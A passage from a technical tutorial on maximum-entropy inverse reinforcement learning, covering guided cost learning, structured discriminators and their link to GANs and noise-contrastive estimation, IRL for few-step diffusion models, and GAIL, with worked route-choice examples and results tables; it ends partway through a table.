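In a 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time, the reward learned from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories was similar to the expert's. Maximum-entropy IRL with a transition model learned from samples missed the high reward at the goal. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, where the transition model was easier to learn, both methods came close to the expert. The hardest test was a simulated children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Using a reward learned from ten recorded human movements and 1,000 sampled trajectories, policy search reached a 100% success rate. The search started from slightly perturbed human movements,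 so its success shows that the reward was good near human play but is little evidence of its quality elsewhere.

Fixed sampling breaks down on long tasks because the variance of the weights multiplies over steps. The squared relative error of the estimate is

(Σ_τ p_θ(τ)²/q(τ) − 1) / M

where p_θ is the current model. Suppose that at each step the model gives one of four actions a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, while q chooses uniformly. Each step then multiplies the sum by 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08. After fifty steps the sum is about 8 × 10¹⁵, so one needs roughly that many trajectories before the typical error falls to the size of Z itself. With fewer, most batches contain no low-cost trajectory and give a far too small estimate, and a rare batch gives an enormous one.

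### Training the sampler

The error disappears if q equals p_θ, because every weight then equals Z. That suggests training q, and the training objective follows from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model. Since log p_θ(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z,

KL(q‖p_θ) = 𝔼_q[log q(τ) − log p_θ(τ)] = −H(q) + 𝔼_q[c(τ)] + log Z

where H(q) = −𝔼_q[log q(τ)] is the entropy of q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Rearranging therefore gives

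log Z = max_q { 𝔼_q[−c(τ)] + H(q) }

and the maximum is at q = p_θ. This turns an impossible sum into a reinforcement-learning problem: find a policy with low expected cost and high entropy. In the taxi example, always taking route A scores 0. Taking the three routes equally often scores −0.828 + 1.099 = 0.270, and the driver's own frequencies score −0.387 + 0.898 = 0.511, the true log Z.

In an environment with random outcomes, a policy determines only the actions. The maximum over policies of expected negative cost plus causal entropy is then the soft value V(s₀) given by the causal recursion.

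### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained the sampler and the cost together. Their policy starts as a random controller or as a rough fit to the demonstrations, and training then repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to all earlier samples.
2. Update the cost, a neural network, on the demonstrations and the importance-weighted samples.
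3. Improve the policy against the new cost, with a limit on how far it may move.

The policy minimises 𝔼_q[c(τ)] + 𝔼_q[log q(τ)], the negative of the expression for log Z. Without the second term, which rewards entropy, the policy would settle on the single lowest-cost trajectory. The policy does not have to reach the optimum before each cost update, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference. Since the samples come from several generations of the policy, the denominator of each weight is the trajectory's average density under all of them.

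Small batches caused a further problem, because a flexible network can lower the cost of the demonstrations without changing the cost of the sampled trajectories. The average demonstration cost then falls without limit while the estimate of log Z stays fixed, so the loss goes to minus infinity. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often, and they fixed it by adding the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Lowering the cost of a demonstration now also raises the estimate of Z. The weights need a density for the demonstrations, which is unknown, so Finn and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the demonstrations. In their later paper on the link with GANs, they mention the current model p_θ as another possible estimate of that density.

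One experiment used a simulated point mass, for which the true distribution was known. With 40 demonstrations, the full method came close to both the mean and the spread of the true trajectories. Without importance weights it overestimated the spread, and without the entropy term the spread collapsed to zero. The Gaussian approximation did little harm. The divergence from the true distribution, summed over 100 steps, was 273 nats with the approximation and 231 with the demonstrations' true density.

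The main simulated tasks were steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. The baselines were relative entropy IRL and a related method that samples near the demonstrations, both extended to neural-network costs. Guided cost learning could learn more complex tasks than either baseline. Extra samples generally did not help the baselines, because each baseline drew all its samples from the same distribution. Guided cost learning also relied on penalties that keep the cost smooth along a trajectory, and it failed to insert the peg without the penalty on sudden changes in the cost's slope.

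The tasks on a real PR2 robot were placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated both by moving the robot's arm by hand. When the researchers wrote their own cost function for the plate task, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The table gives the success rates, which for pouring are the percentage of almonds that landed in the target cup.

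| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The baseline had at least as many samples for learning the cost, so its failure was not due to having fewer. The affine cost, a quadratic function of the robot's raw inputs without learned features, was too simple for pouring.

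Only the last column matters for recovering a reward. For pouring, the policy trained alongside the cost worked at new cup positions, but the finished cost worked poorly for training another policy. Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. On such tasks, the method was better at imitating the demonstrator than at finding out what the demonstrator wanted.

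### When the policy lags behind the cost

The policy always trains on a cost that has just changed. The derivation above gives the exact size of the resulting error, because for any q

𝔼_q[−c(τ)] + H(q) = log Z − KL(q‖p_θ)

An estimate of log Z from the policy's cost and entropy is too small by the divergence between the policy and the current model. Importance weighting can reduce the error, but only for trajectories that the policy sometimes produces. Even then, the logarithm of the sample average underestimates log Z on average, because the logarithm is concave.

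The loss for the cost is the average demonstration cost plus log Z, so underestimating log Z hides mistakes in the cost. Suppose there is a fourth route, D, through a pedestrian zone, which the driver never takes and the policy has not yet tried. The cost network has learned to give A a low cost and, because D looks similar on the map, also gives D a cost of 0. The true Z rises from 5/3 to 8/3, and the model gives D a probability of 37.5%. The samples contain only A, B and C, so the estimated Z is still 5/3 and the loss does not reflect the error. No gradient raises the cost of D until the policy tries D.

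Further policy training normally corrects this. D has the same low cost as A, so a policy that minimises cost and explores will find it, and the next cost update will raise D's cost. If training stops first, or if the policy cannot reach the region, D's learned cost stays too low. Another policy trained on the finished cost could then drive through the pedestrian zone, even though the original policy may never have done so. This is a plausible explanation for the pouring result, since Finn and colleagues attribute the local nature of their costs to the choice of sampling distribution.

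### Updating after every demonstration

Guided cost learning needs a batch of trajectories for each estimate of log Z, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into one term per trajectory. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an upper bound that does split. If all the weights w_j lie between two positive limits, the logarithm of their average exceeds the average of their logarithms by at most a constant. Minimising the bound over θ then amounts to minimising

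𝔼_demo[c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_q[c_θ(τ)]

so a program can update the cost with each new pair of one expert sample and one policy sample. It uses a Newton step, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, and then updates the policy.

The constant can be large, for example 18.6 nats when trajectory costs range from 0 to 20 and q is uniform. For a fixed policy, the simplified loss has no minimum unless the costs are bounded. If the policy takes the three taxi routes equally often, lowering the cost of A and raising that of C would reduce the loss indefinitely. The method therefore depends on bounded costs, a penalty on large parameter changes and a policy that is updated as the costs change.

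Ghanem and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, giving it one expert trajectory per task with only the states recorded. The scores below are true rewards averaged over all training episodes and scaled so that the expert scores 1.

| Task | Guided cost learning | Best of four other methods | Recursive deep IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.92 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.68 |
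| HalfCheetah (running) | −0.226 | −0.32 | 0.496 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 0.69 | 0.799 | 0.803 |

Averaging over all episodes favours methods that learn quickly, which was the aim here, but is less informative about the final cost. The results also varied widely between the twelve runs. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation was 0.59 for the new method and 1.27 for guided cost learning. All the methods used the same planning controller as their policy, although the competitors normally use reinforcement learning. Ghanem and colleagues chose that controller because it suits updates at every step, which may have favoured their method.

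In another test, a target inferred the reward of a radar that was pursuing it. A radar steered by the learned reward earned an average of 925 under the true reward, compared with 423 for guided cost learning. The cost networks in all the experiments were small, with two layers of 16 units for the control tasks and one layer of 128 for the radar. The Newton step uses a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, so larger networks would require an approximation that the experiments did not test.

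## A trajectory classifier that contains the policy's density

Guided cost learning estimates Z from batches of weighted trajectories. In their 2016 paper on GANs, Finn and colleagues obtained the same kind of update from a classifier that separates demonstrations from the policy's trajectories. For a fixed policy, the best such classifier is D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), and an ordinary GAN trains a network to output this fraction directly. In imitation learning, however, the program knows how probable each of its policy's actions was, so only p is unknown. Finn and colleagues put the known q into the formula and replaced p with the maximum-entropy model:

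D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

This is a *structured discriminator*. Training adjusts only the cost c, usually a neural network, and the single number Z. The logit is

logit(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

which is the logit of noise-contrastive estimation with the policy as the noise and one noise sample per demonstration. In code, one takes an ordinary classifier network and subtracts log q(τ) just before the final sigmoid. The network's output is then −c, and the sigmoid's trainable bias is −log Z.

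As in NCE, with plentiful data and a flexible cost function, the best classifier has exp(−c)/Z equal to p, as long as the policy has a nonzero probability of taking each trajectory that the expert takes. The table shows this under three policies for route A, which the driver takes on 60% of journeys.

| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Best D for A | Logit | log q | Logit + log q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
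| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.643 | 0.588 | −1.099 | −0.511 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.099 | −1.609 | −0.511 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.511 | −0.511 |

The last column is −c − log Z, which equals log 0.6 in every row. The best cost stays the same when the policy changes, whereas an ordinary discriminator has to learn a new output after each policy update. Finn and colleagues suggested that this could make training more stable, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test it. In the last row the policy matches the expert, so the classifier can do no better than chance, but its cost still contains the expert's preferences.

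### How the environment's probabilities cancel

In an environment with random outcomes, the probability of a trajectory depends on the environment as well as the policy:

q(τ) = P(s₀) Π_t π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

The 2008 maximum-entropy model multiplies exp(−c(τ))/Z by the same factors P. As in relative entropy IRL, they cancel in the ratio, which leaves

logit(τ) = −c(τ) − Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) − log Z

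The three terms are the total reward, the policy's negated log-probabilities, and the constant. Suppose a policy reaches the airport by route A, choosing its road at three junctions with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The product of these probabilities is 0.2, and its negative log is 1.609. With a cost of 0 and log Z = 0.511, the logit is 1.609 − 0.511 = 1.099 and D is 0.75, as in the table's second row.

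The cancellation doesn't correct how the 2008 model handles chance. In the previous section's level-crossing example, the best classifier still assigns the same cost to a raised barrier and a lowered one.

### The fitted constant

Finn and colleagues proved three results about this classifier, concerning Z, the cost and the policy. Let μ be an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy trajectories. The classifier implies an estimate of the mixture's density,

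μ̃(τ) = ½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ)

so that D(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / (2Z μ̃(τ)). As with any NCE classifier, the best Z makes the average of 1 − D over the demonstrations equal to the average of D over the policy's trajectories. The two averages of D therefore add to one, which means that 2𝔼_μ[D(τ)] = 1. Substituting the expression for D gives

Z = 𝔼_μ[exp(−c(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

This formula estimates the normalising constant Z by importance sampling, with samples from the mixture and μ̃ as their assumed density. Because μ̃ also contains Z, the formula is an equation to solve for Z, and training the sigmoid's bias solves it gradually.

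### The gradient of the cost

When guided cost learning adds the demonstrations to its samples, its loss for the cost is

L_IRL(θ) = 𝔼_demo[c_θ(τ)] + log 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

Its gradient, with the weights 1/μ̃ held constant, is

𝔼_demo[∇c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_μ[(exp(−c_θ(τ))/μ̃(τ)) ∇c_θ(τ)] / 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ))/μ̃(τ)]

The denominator is the fitted Z. For the classifier, the NCE gradient is

𝔼_demo[(1 − D) ∇c_θ] − 𝔼_q[D ∇c_θ] = 𝔼_demo[∇c_θ] − 2𝔼_μ[D ∇c_θ]

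Replacing 2D by exp(−c_θ)/(Z μ̃) turns this into the gradient of L_IRL. A step that improves the classifier is therefore also a step of sample-based inverse reinforcement learning.

### The policy's loss

The original GAN trains its generator to minimise the average of log(1 − D) on generated samples. This gives a weak signal when the samples are easy to recognise, so practitioners often minimise −log D instead. Finn and colleagues add the two, which gives the negative of the logit:

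𝔼_q[log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ)] = 𝔼_q[c(τ)] + 𝔼_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

The right-hand side is expected cost minus entropy plus log Z. The policy can't change log Z, so it minimises the same quantity as in guided cost learning, and an error in the fitted Z does not affect its updates. When actions have random outcomes, Σ log π(a_t|s_t) replaces log q(τ), and the entropy becomes causal entropy.

All the signs above treat energy as cost. In the paper's section on general energy-based models, the energy has the opposite sign in both the loss and the discriminator, so minimising the loss as printed would raise the energy of the data.

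### How far the equivalence goes

Finn and colleagues call the two methods precisely equivalent. The algebra is correct, but it applies to a particular version of guided cost learning. The proof uses the current model as the density of the demonstrations, whereas the robot experiments used a fitted Gaussian. The proof also holds the importance weights constant while differentiating, so the two losses have the same gradient at each step but are different functions.

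A more important limit concerns Z. The paper describes the estimate as unbiased whatever the policy. That would be true if the weights used the demonstrations' actual density, but the classifier uses its own current model. In the three-route example, suppose all costs are still zero and the policy takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The true Z is 3, because exp(0) = 1 for each route. The classifier's best Z solves

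Z = 0.8/(1/Z + 0.2) + 0.6/(1/Z + 0.3) + 0.6/(1/Z + 0.5)

where each numerator is the driver's probability plus the policy's. The solution is about 3.37. More data would not correct this, since the calculation already uses exact probabilities. Plain importance sampling from the same policy would average exactly 3.

The gradients differ as well:

| Route | Gradient of the likelihood loss | Gradient of the classifier's loss |
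|---|---|---|
| A | 0.267 | 0.122 |
| B | −0.033 | 0.002 |
| C | −0.233 | −0.124 |

Both steps lower the cost of A and raise the cost of C, but the classifier's step is about half as large and moves the cost of B very slightly in the wrong direction. With a flexible cost function, these differences affect only the path of training, because the classifier's optimum is still the expert's distribution.

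If the cost network is too simple, the classifier and maximum likelihood can also arrive at different costs. Suppose the network cannot distinguish B from C. Maximum likelihood then gives each of them a probability of 0.2, which makes them 1.10 more costly than A. A classifier trained to its optimum gives a difference of 1.14 against the policy above and 0.90 against a policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the learned cost depends partly on which policy supplied the noise.

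The fitted Z is correct in two cases. In one, the model already matches the expert, so the assumed density of the demonstrations is right. In the other, the policy samples exactly from the current model. D is then one half for every trajectory, and the classifier's gradient becomes

½ (𝔼_demo[∇c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_model[∇c_θ(τ)])

This is half the likelihood gradient, and the factor of one half can be absorbed into the step size. If the policy matches the current cost throughout training, the method therefore performs exact maximum-likelihood IRL, even when the cost function is too simple. When the policy doesn't fully match the current cost, the equivalence to maximum-entropy IRL is approximate.

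### Relation to GANs and maximum likelihood

The factor of one half appeared earlier in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014), which compares NCE with GANs. Both use the same classification loss, but NCE puts the learned model in the classifier, while GANs put it in the generator. Goodfellow proved that if NCE copies the model after every step and uses the copy as noise, its expected gradient is half the likelihood gradient. The copy must stay fixed during differentiation, because if the noise changed with the model, D would be one half for all parameters and the gradient would be zero.

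| Method | Where the learned density is | What the classifier compares the data with |
|---|---|---|
| NCE | In the classifier | Fixed noise |
| Maximum likelihood, in Goodfellow's form | In the classifier | A fresh copy of the model |
| GAN | In the generator | The generator's samples |
| Structured discriminator | In the classifier | A policy trained to match the model |

Sampling from an energy-based model of trajectories is hard, so we cannot simply copy the model and draw samples from the copy. The structured discriminator uses the policy as an approximate copy of the model.

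Goodfellow also showed that a GAN's generator cannot follow the likelihood gradient, whichever discriminator is used. To follow it, the generator would need a reward of p/q for each sample, which is the exponential of the best classifier's logit. The original GAN loss gives it log(1 + p/q), and Finn and colleagues give the policy the logit, log(p/q). For the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the likelihood rewards are 3, 1 and 0.2, the GAN rewards are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.18, and the logits are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. Likelihood rewards have high variance early in training, when a rare sample with a large p/q can outweigh all the others.

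Finn and colleagues' method fits the cost, but not the policy, by maximum likelihood. The policy minimises KL(q‖p_θ), which heavily penalises trajectories that are improbable under the model. Maximum likelihood would instead heavily penalise the policy for giving low probability to anything the expert does. The difference matters when the policy is too simple to copy the expert. If drivers pass a traffic island on the left or the right, and the policy can only produce one bell curve of steering angles, maximum likelihood centres the curve on the island, while the adversarial objective moves it to one side.

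Finn and colleagues gave this as a reason to use adversarial training even when one could maximise the likelihood directly. Kalai (2022), writing about text generation, disagreed, arguing that the contrast between maximising likelihood and minimising distinguishability is largely artificial and holds only for limited models, and that maximum likelihood is the more efficient way to make samples hard to distinguish from data. The two arguments are compatible because the traffic-island example depends on a limited policy. For a sufficiently expressive policy, the main reason to prefer the adversarial method is that it also learns a cost and trains the policy on the states its own actions lead to.

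### What a trained policy adds as noise

An improving policy supplies *hard negatives*, samples that resemble the data closely enough to reveal errors in the energy. Gao, Nijkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models*, used the structured discriminator for images. Their noise came from a normalising flow, a generator whose density can be computed exactly. They first fitted the flow to the images by maximum likelihood, but an energy-based classifier could still easily recognise its samples, so they trained the flow against the classifier as well. Subtracting log q from the logit helps here because it makes the energy account for everything the flow has learned as well as what it still gets wrong.

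Adversarial updates may not always be necessary. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) trains a flow alongside the energy, using a separate objective instead of an adversarial one, and reports that this is numerically stable. It uses ranking NCE and learns policies, whereas Gao and colleagues modelled whole images, so the need for an adversary may depend on the data. *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022) uses past copies of the energy-based model as noise, much as Goodfellow proposed. Its results got worse as the interval between copies grew, which suggests that outdated noise is less effective.

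Training the noise distribution also makes the optimisation harder, because every cost update changes the policy's reward and every policy update changes the classification task. Goodfellow pointed out that the original convergence argument for GANs assumes direct updates to the probability distributions. With neural networks, the two players may oscillate without converging.

The classification loss also stops measuring progress when the policy matches the current model exactly. The loss is then 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, however far the model is from the expert. A practitioner needs another measure, such as the policy's performance on the task.

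Long trajectories are the most serious practical difficulty. The density chasm widens with every step, so D is soon close to 0 or 1 for nearly every sample, and the gradient then carries little information about which actions were responsible. Each demonstration also counts as only one positive example, however many steps it has. The classifier does keep the importance weights bounded, because exp(−c)/(Z μ̃) equals 2D, which is at most 2.

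Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported the first implementation of the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and tested it on four simulated control tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The method came fairly close to the expert only on Pendulum, the simplest task, where it scored −262, against −180 for the expert and −655 for random actions. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, it scored 461, against 1,538 for the expert. On Swimmer it scored −10.6, hardly better than random actions at −11.5, against 141 for the expert.

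Fu and colleagues found that a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. Their version, which classifies single steps, scored 1,239 on Ant and 139 on Swimmer. Both versions used the same demonstrations, tasks, policy-training algorithm and number of samples, so the failure probably comes from classifying whole trajectories rather than from the adversarial game. Guided cost learning had worked with whole trajectories on a real robot, but it relied on penalties that kept the cost smooth.

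### Training image generators by inverse reinforcement learning

Finn and colleagues proposed using the same idea to train energy-based models of other data. Later work applied it to *diffusion models*, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A model may use 1,000 steps, each of which requires running a large neural network. With only ten steps, the images are much worse.

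A diffusion model learns to imitate each step of a fixed path from noise to image, and it goes wrong when fewer, larger steps take it off that path. This resembles the compounding error of behavioural cloning. *Generalized Contrastive Divergence* (Yoon, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as inverse reinforcement learning, with the diffusion model as the policy and real images as demonstrations of where a trajectory should end. Nothing prescribes the intermediate steps, and the reward is the negative energy of the final image.

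A structured discriminator needs the generator's density, but computing the probability of a finished image would mean adding up all the noisy paths that could lead to it. Yoon and colleagues therefore dropped the classifier and kept the underlying game. With E for the energy, p for the density of real images and q for that of generated ones, they solve

min_E max_q { KL(p‖p_E) − KL(q‖p_E) }

where p_E is the energy-based model. Each divergence contains log Z, so it cancels, leaving

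min_E max_q { 𝔼_data[E(x)] − 𝔼_q[E(x)] + H(q) }

apart from a constant. This is the maximum-likelihood loss with the previous section's formula for log Z put into it. If the models are flexible enough, the game is in equilibrium when both match the data. The game itself was not new, but using a diffusion model as the sampler was.

The first test used points in a plane, grouped in eight clusters. Yoon and colleagues measured the sliced Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the generated points would have to move to match the data. An ordinary diffusion model scored 0.967 with five steps and 0.123 with 1,000. After further training with the new method, a five-step model reached 0.086. Without the entropy term it reached 0.152, still a large improvement, but its energy barely distinguished data from uniformly scattered points, scoring 0.513 where chance is 0.5 and the best possible score is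 about 0.906. With the entropy term, the energy scored 0.880.

That version estimated the entropy from distances between neighbouring samples, which does not work well for images. Yoon, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models*, replaced the entropy of the final image with the computable entropies of the individual steps. They also trained a value function to predict the future cost from each intermediate image, so they could improve each step separately instead of passing gradients back through the whole trajectory.

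On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a ten-step model trained this way had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 3.19, compared with 3.21 for the original diffusion model with 1,000 steps. FID compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, this training lowered the ten-step model's FID from 50.3 to 2.68, close to the 2.44 of a standard sampler that runs the network 79 times. The method did less well on larger pictures of bedrooms, where it scored 5.93 with four steps and a competing method scored 5.22 with two.

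The 2024 experiments also repeated the comparison with and without the entropy term. One test used the energy to detect manufacturing defects after training only on images of normal objects. A detection score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Task | With entropy term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten steps (FID, lower is better) | 3.19 | 3.77 |
| ImageNet, ten steps (FID, lower is better) | 2.68 | 2.72 |
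| ImageNet, four steps (FID, lower is better) | 3.21 | 3.65 |
| Detecting defective objects (higher is better) | 97.0 | 67.9 |
| Locating the defect (higher is better) | 97.1 | 84.6 |

Removing the entropy term made the images slightly worse and the energy much worse. Without it, the generator supplies negatives only where energy is lowest. As in the robot's pouring task, imitation can be good while the learned energy is poor. Too much entropy also does harm. In the two-dimensional test, the largest entropy weight produced samples close to noise, and the method behaved much like ordinary NCE.

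The approach requires training several networks together and tuning several settings, and the number of steps is fixed at training time. Later methods have kept parts of it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, returned to a structured discriminator, but built it from two generative models:

D(x) = p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + p_ref(x))

Here p_ref is a frozen copy of a trained image model that supplies the generated samples, and p_θ is the copy being trained. Both densities integrate to one by construction, so there is no Z to learn. Repeating the procedure with a new frozen copy gives a slow version of Goodfellow's scheme. The repeated procedure lowered the FID of strong diffusion models from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, and each round took less than 1% of the original training.

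Zheng and colleagues met the same difficulty with images that arises with long trajectories. The log-likelihood of an image can be in the thousands, which pushes D to 0 or 1, so they multiply the logit by a factor β. With β below one, the best model is proportional to p_ref^(1−1/β) · p^(1/β) rather than equal to p, the density of the data. In the three-route example with a uniform reference and β = ½, the driver's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This exaggeration may improve the look of images, but it would distort an estimate of how much an expert prefers one route to another. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) builds on the same discriminator for models that generate text by diffusion.

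*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a small policy to choose its settings at each step, such as how much fresh noise to add. A discriminator compares the intermediate images with real images at the same noise level, and its output trains the policy directly. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the method took about a ninth of the computation needed to test 512 combinations of three settings, but more than twice that needed to test 25 combinations of two. It matches the states an expert would visit without learning a reward.

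## Generative adversarial imitation learning

A structured discriminator contains a cost because it also contains the policy's density. Ho and Ermon (2016) had proposed a simpler version of the game a few months earlier in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), with an ordinary classifier that does not use this density. They observed that many researchers judge IRL algorithms by how well the resulting policy acts, and asked why a learner that only needs to act should compute a cost first. GAIL trains the policy directly.

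### Matching occupancy measures

The derivation describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

where γ < 1 discounts later visits. If a driver makes a certain turn at the third junction on 60% of journeys and nowhere else, then with γ = 0.9 that turn has an occupancy of 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486.

The expected discounted cost of a policy is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a) over all states and actions. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, since dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over actions gives π(a|s). One can therefore optimise over occupancy measures instead of policies, which makes the problem convex.

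Ho and Ermon begin with maximum causal entropy IRL and subtract a *regulariser* ψ(c), a penalty on costs that the designer considers implausible:

max_c { min_π ( 𝔼_π[c] − H(π) ) − 𝔼_demo[c] − ψ(c) }

The inner minimum is −log Z (or the negative soft value of the start state, when outcomes are random), so without ψ this is the maximum-entropy objective of the earlier sections. Standard practice would be to find the best cost and then run reinforcement learning on it. Because the expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, one can exchange the minimum and the maximum and get the same policy in one step:

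min_π { −H(π) + max_c [ Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) ] }

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and the sum runs over state-action pairs. The inner maximum depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. Regularised IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore finds a high-entropy policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and the regulariser determines how closeness is measured.

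If ψ is constant, any difference between the policy and the expert makes the inner maximum infinite, so the two must match exactly. This is impractical with a finite set of recordings, because the policy could never enter a state that the recordings miss. If ψ allows only costs that are bounded weighted sums of chosen features, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy term. That version works in large environments, but the policy can fail to imitate the expert if the features leave out something the expert cares about.

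### A regulariser that produces a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost and still works with limited data. Theirs requires the cost to be negative everywhere, so one can write it as c = log(1 − D) with D between 0 and 1. In that notation the penalty is

ψ(c) = 𝔼_demo[−log D − log(1 − D)]

It is smallest when the expert's actions have a cost of log ½ ≈ −0.69, and it grows without limit as their cost approaches zero. Putting it into the inner maximum cancels the two terms with log(1 − D) under the expert, which leaves

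max_D { 𝔼_demo[log D(s,a)] + 𝔼_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] }

This is the GAN classification loss with its sign reversed, for a classifier of single state-action pairs. With occupancy measures scaled to add to one, the best classifier is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), and the maximum equals D_JS − log 4, where D_JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

D_JS = KL(ρ_π‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m), with m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2

The divergence is zero when the two occupancy measures are equal and at most log 4 ≈ 1.39. If we treat the choice of route as a single action, the classification loss for the novice who takes the three routes equally often was 1.28, so the novice's divergence from the driver is 0.106.

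### The algorithm

Training alternates between three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the classifier better at separating these pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward for each step.

Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the third step. TRPO limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, which protects the policy from noisy gradients. The policy learns from the total reward that follows each action, so it can learn to avoid a turning that looks harmless but leads to streets the expert never visits.

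In the paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, which is the opposite of the convention here, so the policy minimises log D. Using that formula in a program where D is the probability that the pair came from the expert will train the policy to behave as unlike the expert as possible.

GAIL differs from the trajectory classifier of Finn and colleagues in two ways. It classifies single steps, so a demonstration of 50 steps supplies 50 positive examples, and it does not require the probabilities of the policy's actions.

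### The experiments

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* compared GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with behavioural cloning, feature matching, and a game-theoretic variant of feature matching that minimises the worst excess cost on any single feature. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true reward, and each demonstration consisted of about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives true rewards on seven of the tasks for the smallest number of demonstrations.

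| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic variant | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
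| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | not reported | −67.2 |

GAIL usually reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated person learning to walk, GAIL still scored much higher than behavioral cloning when both had 240 demonstrations (10,362 versus 5,661).

Cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than random actions, which earn −43.2. A small entropy bonus (λ = 0.001) raised its score to −32.4, still far below cloning. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8, and GAIL scored between −8.3 and −5.0 depending on the bonus. Feature matching also scored very slightly higher than GAIL on Mountain Car for three of the four dataset sizes, although the paper's text describes GAIL as always better than the baselines on the three classic tasks, which include Mountain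 Car.

Two details of the set-up favoured GAIL over cloning. First, the demonstrations were deliberately sparse. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reproduced this set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* by keeping only every twentieth step, and they note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. Second, GAIL trained in the simulator for 25 million steps on most of the harder tasks and 75 million on Humanoid, while cloning used none. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is about as much interaction as the expert needed to learn from the true reward. The results are therefore strong evidence that GAIL needs few demonstrations, but only where extensive interaction with the environment is practical.

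### Why no reward is left

When training succeeds, D is 0.5 in all cases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey, notes. In the three-route example, an ordinary and a structured classifier then give identical outputs, but only the structured one still contains the driver's preferences:

| Route | Driver and policy | D, both classifiers | Logit, both classifiers | GAIL reward | Energy inside the structured classifier |
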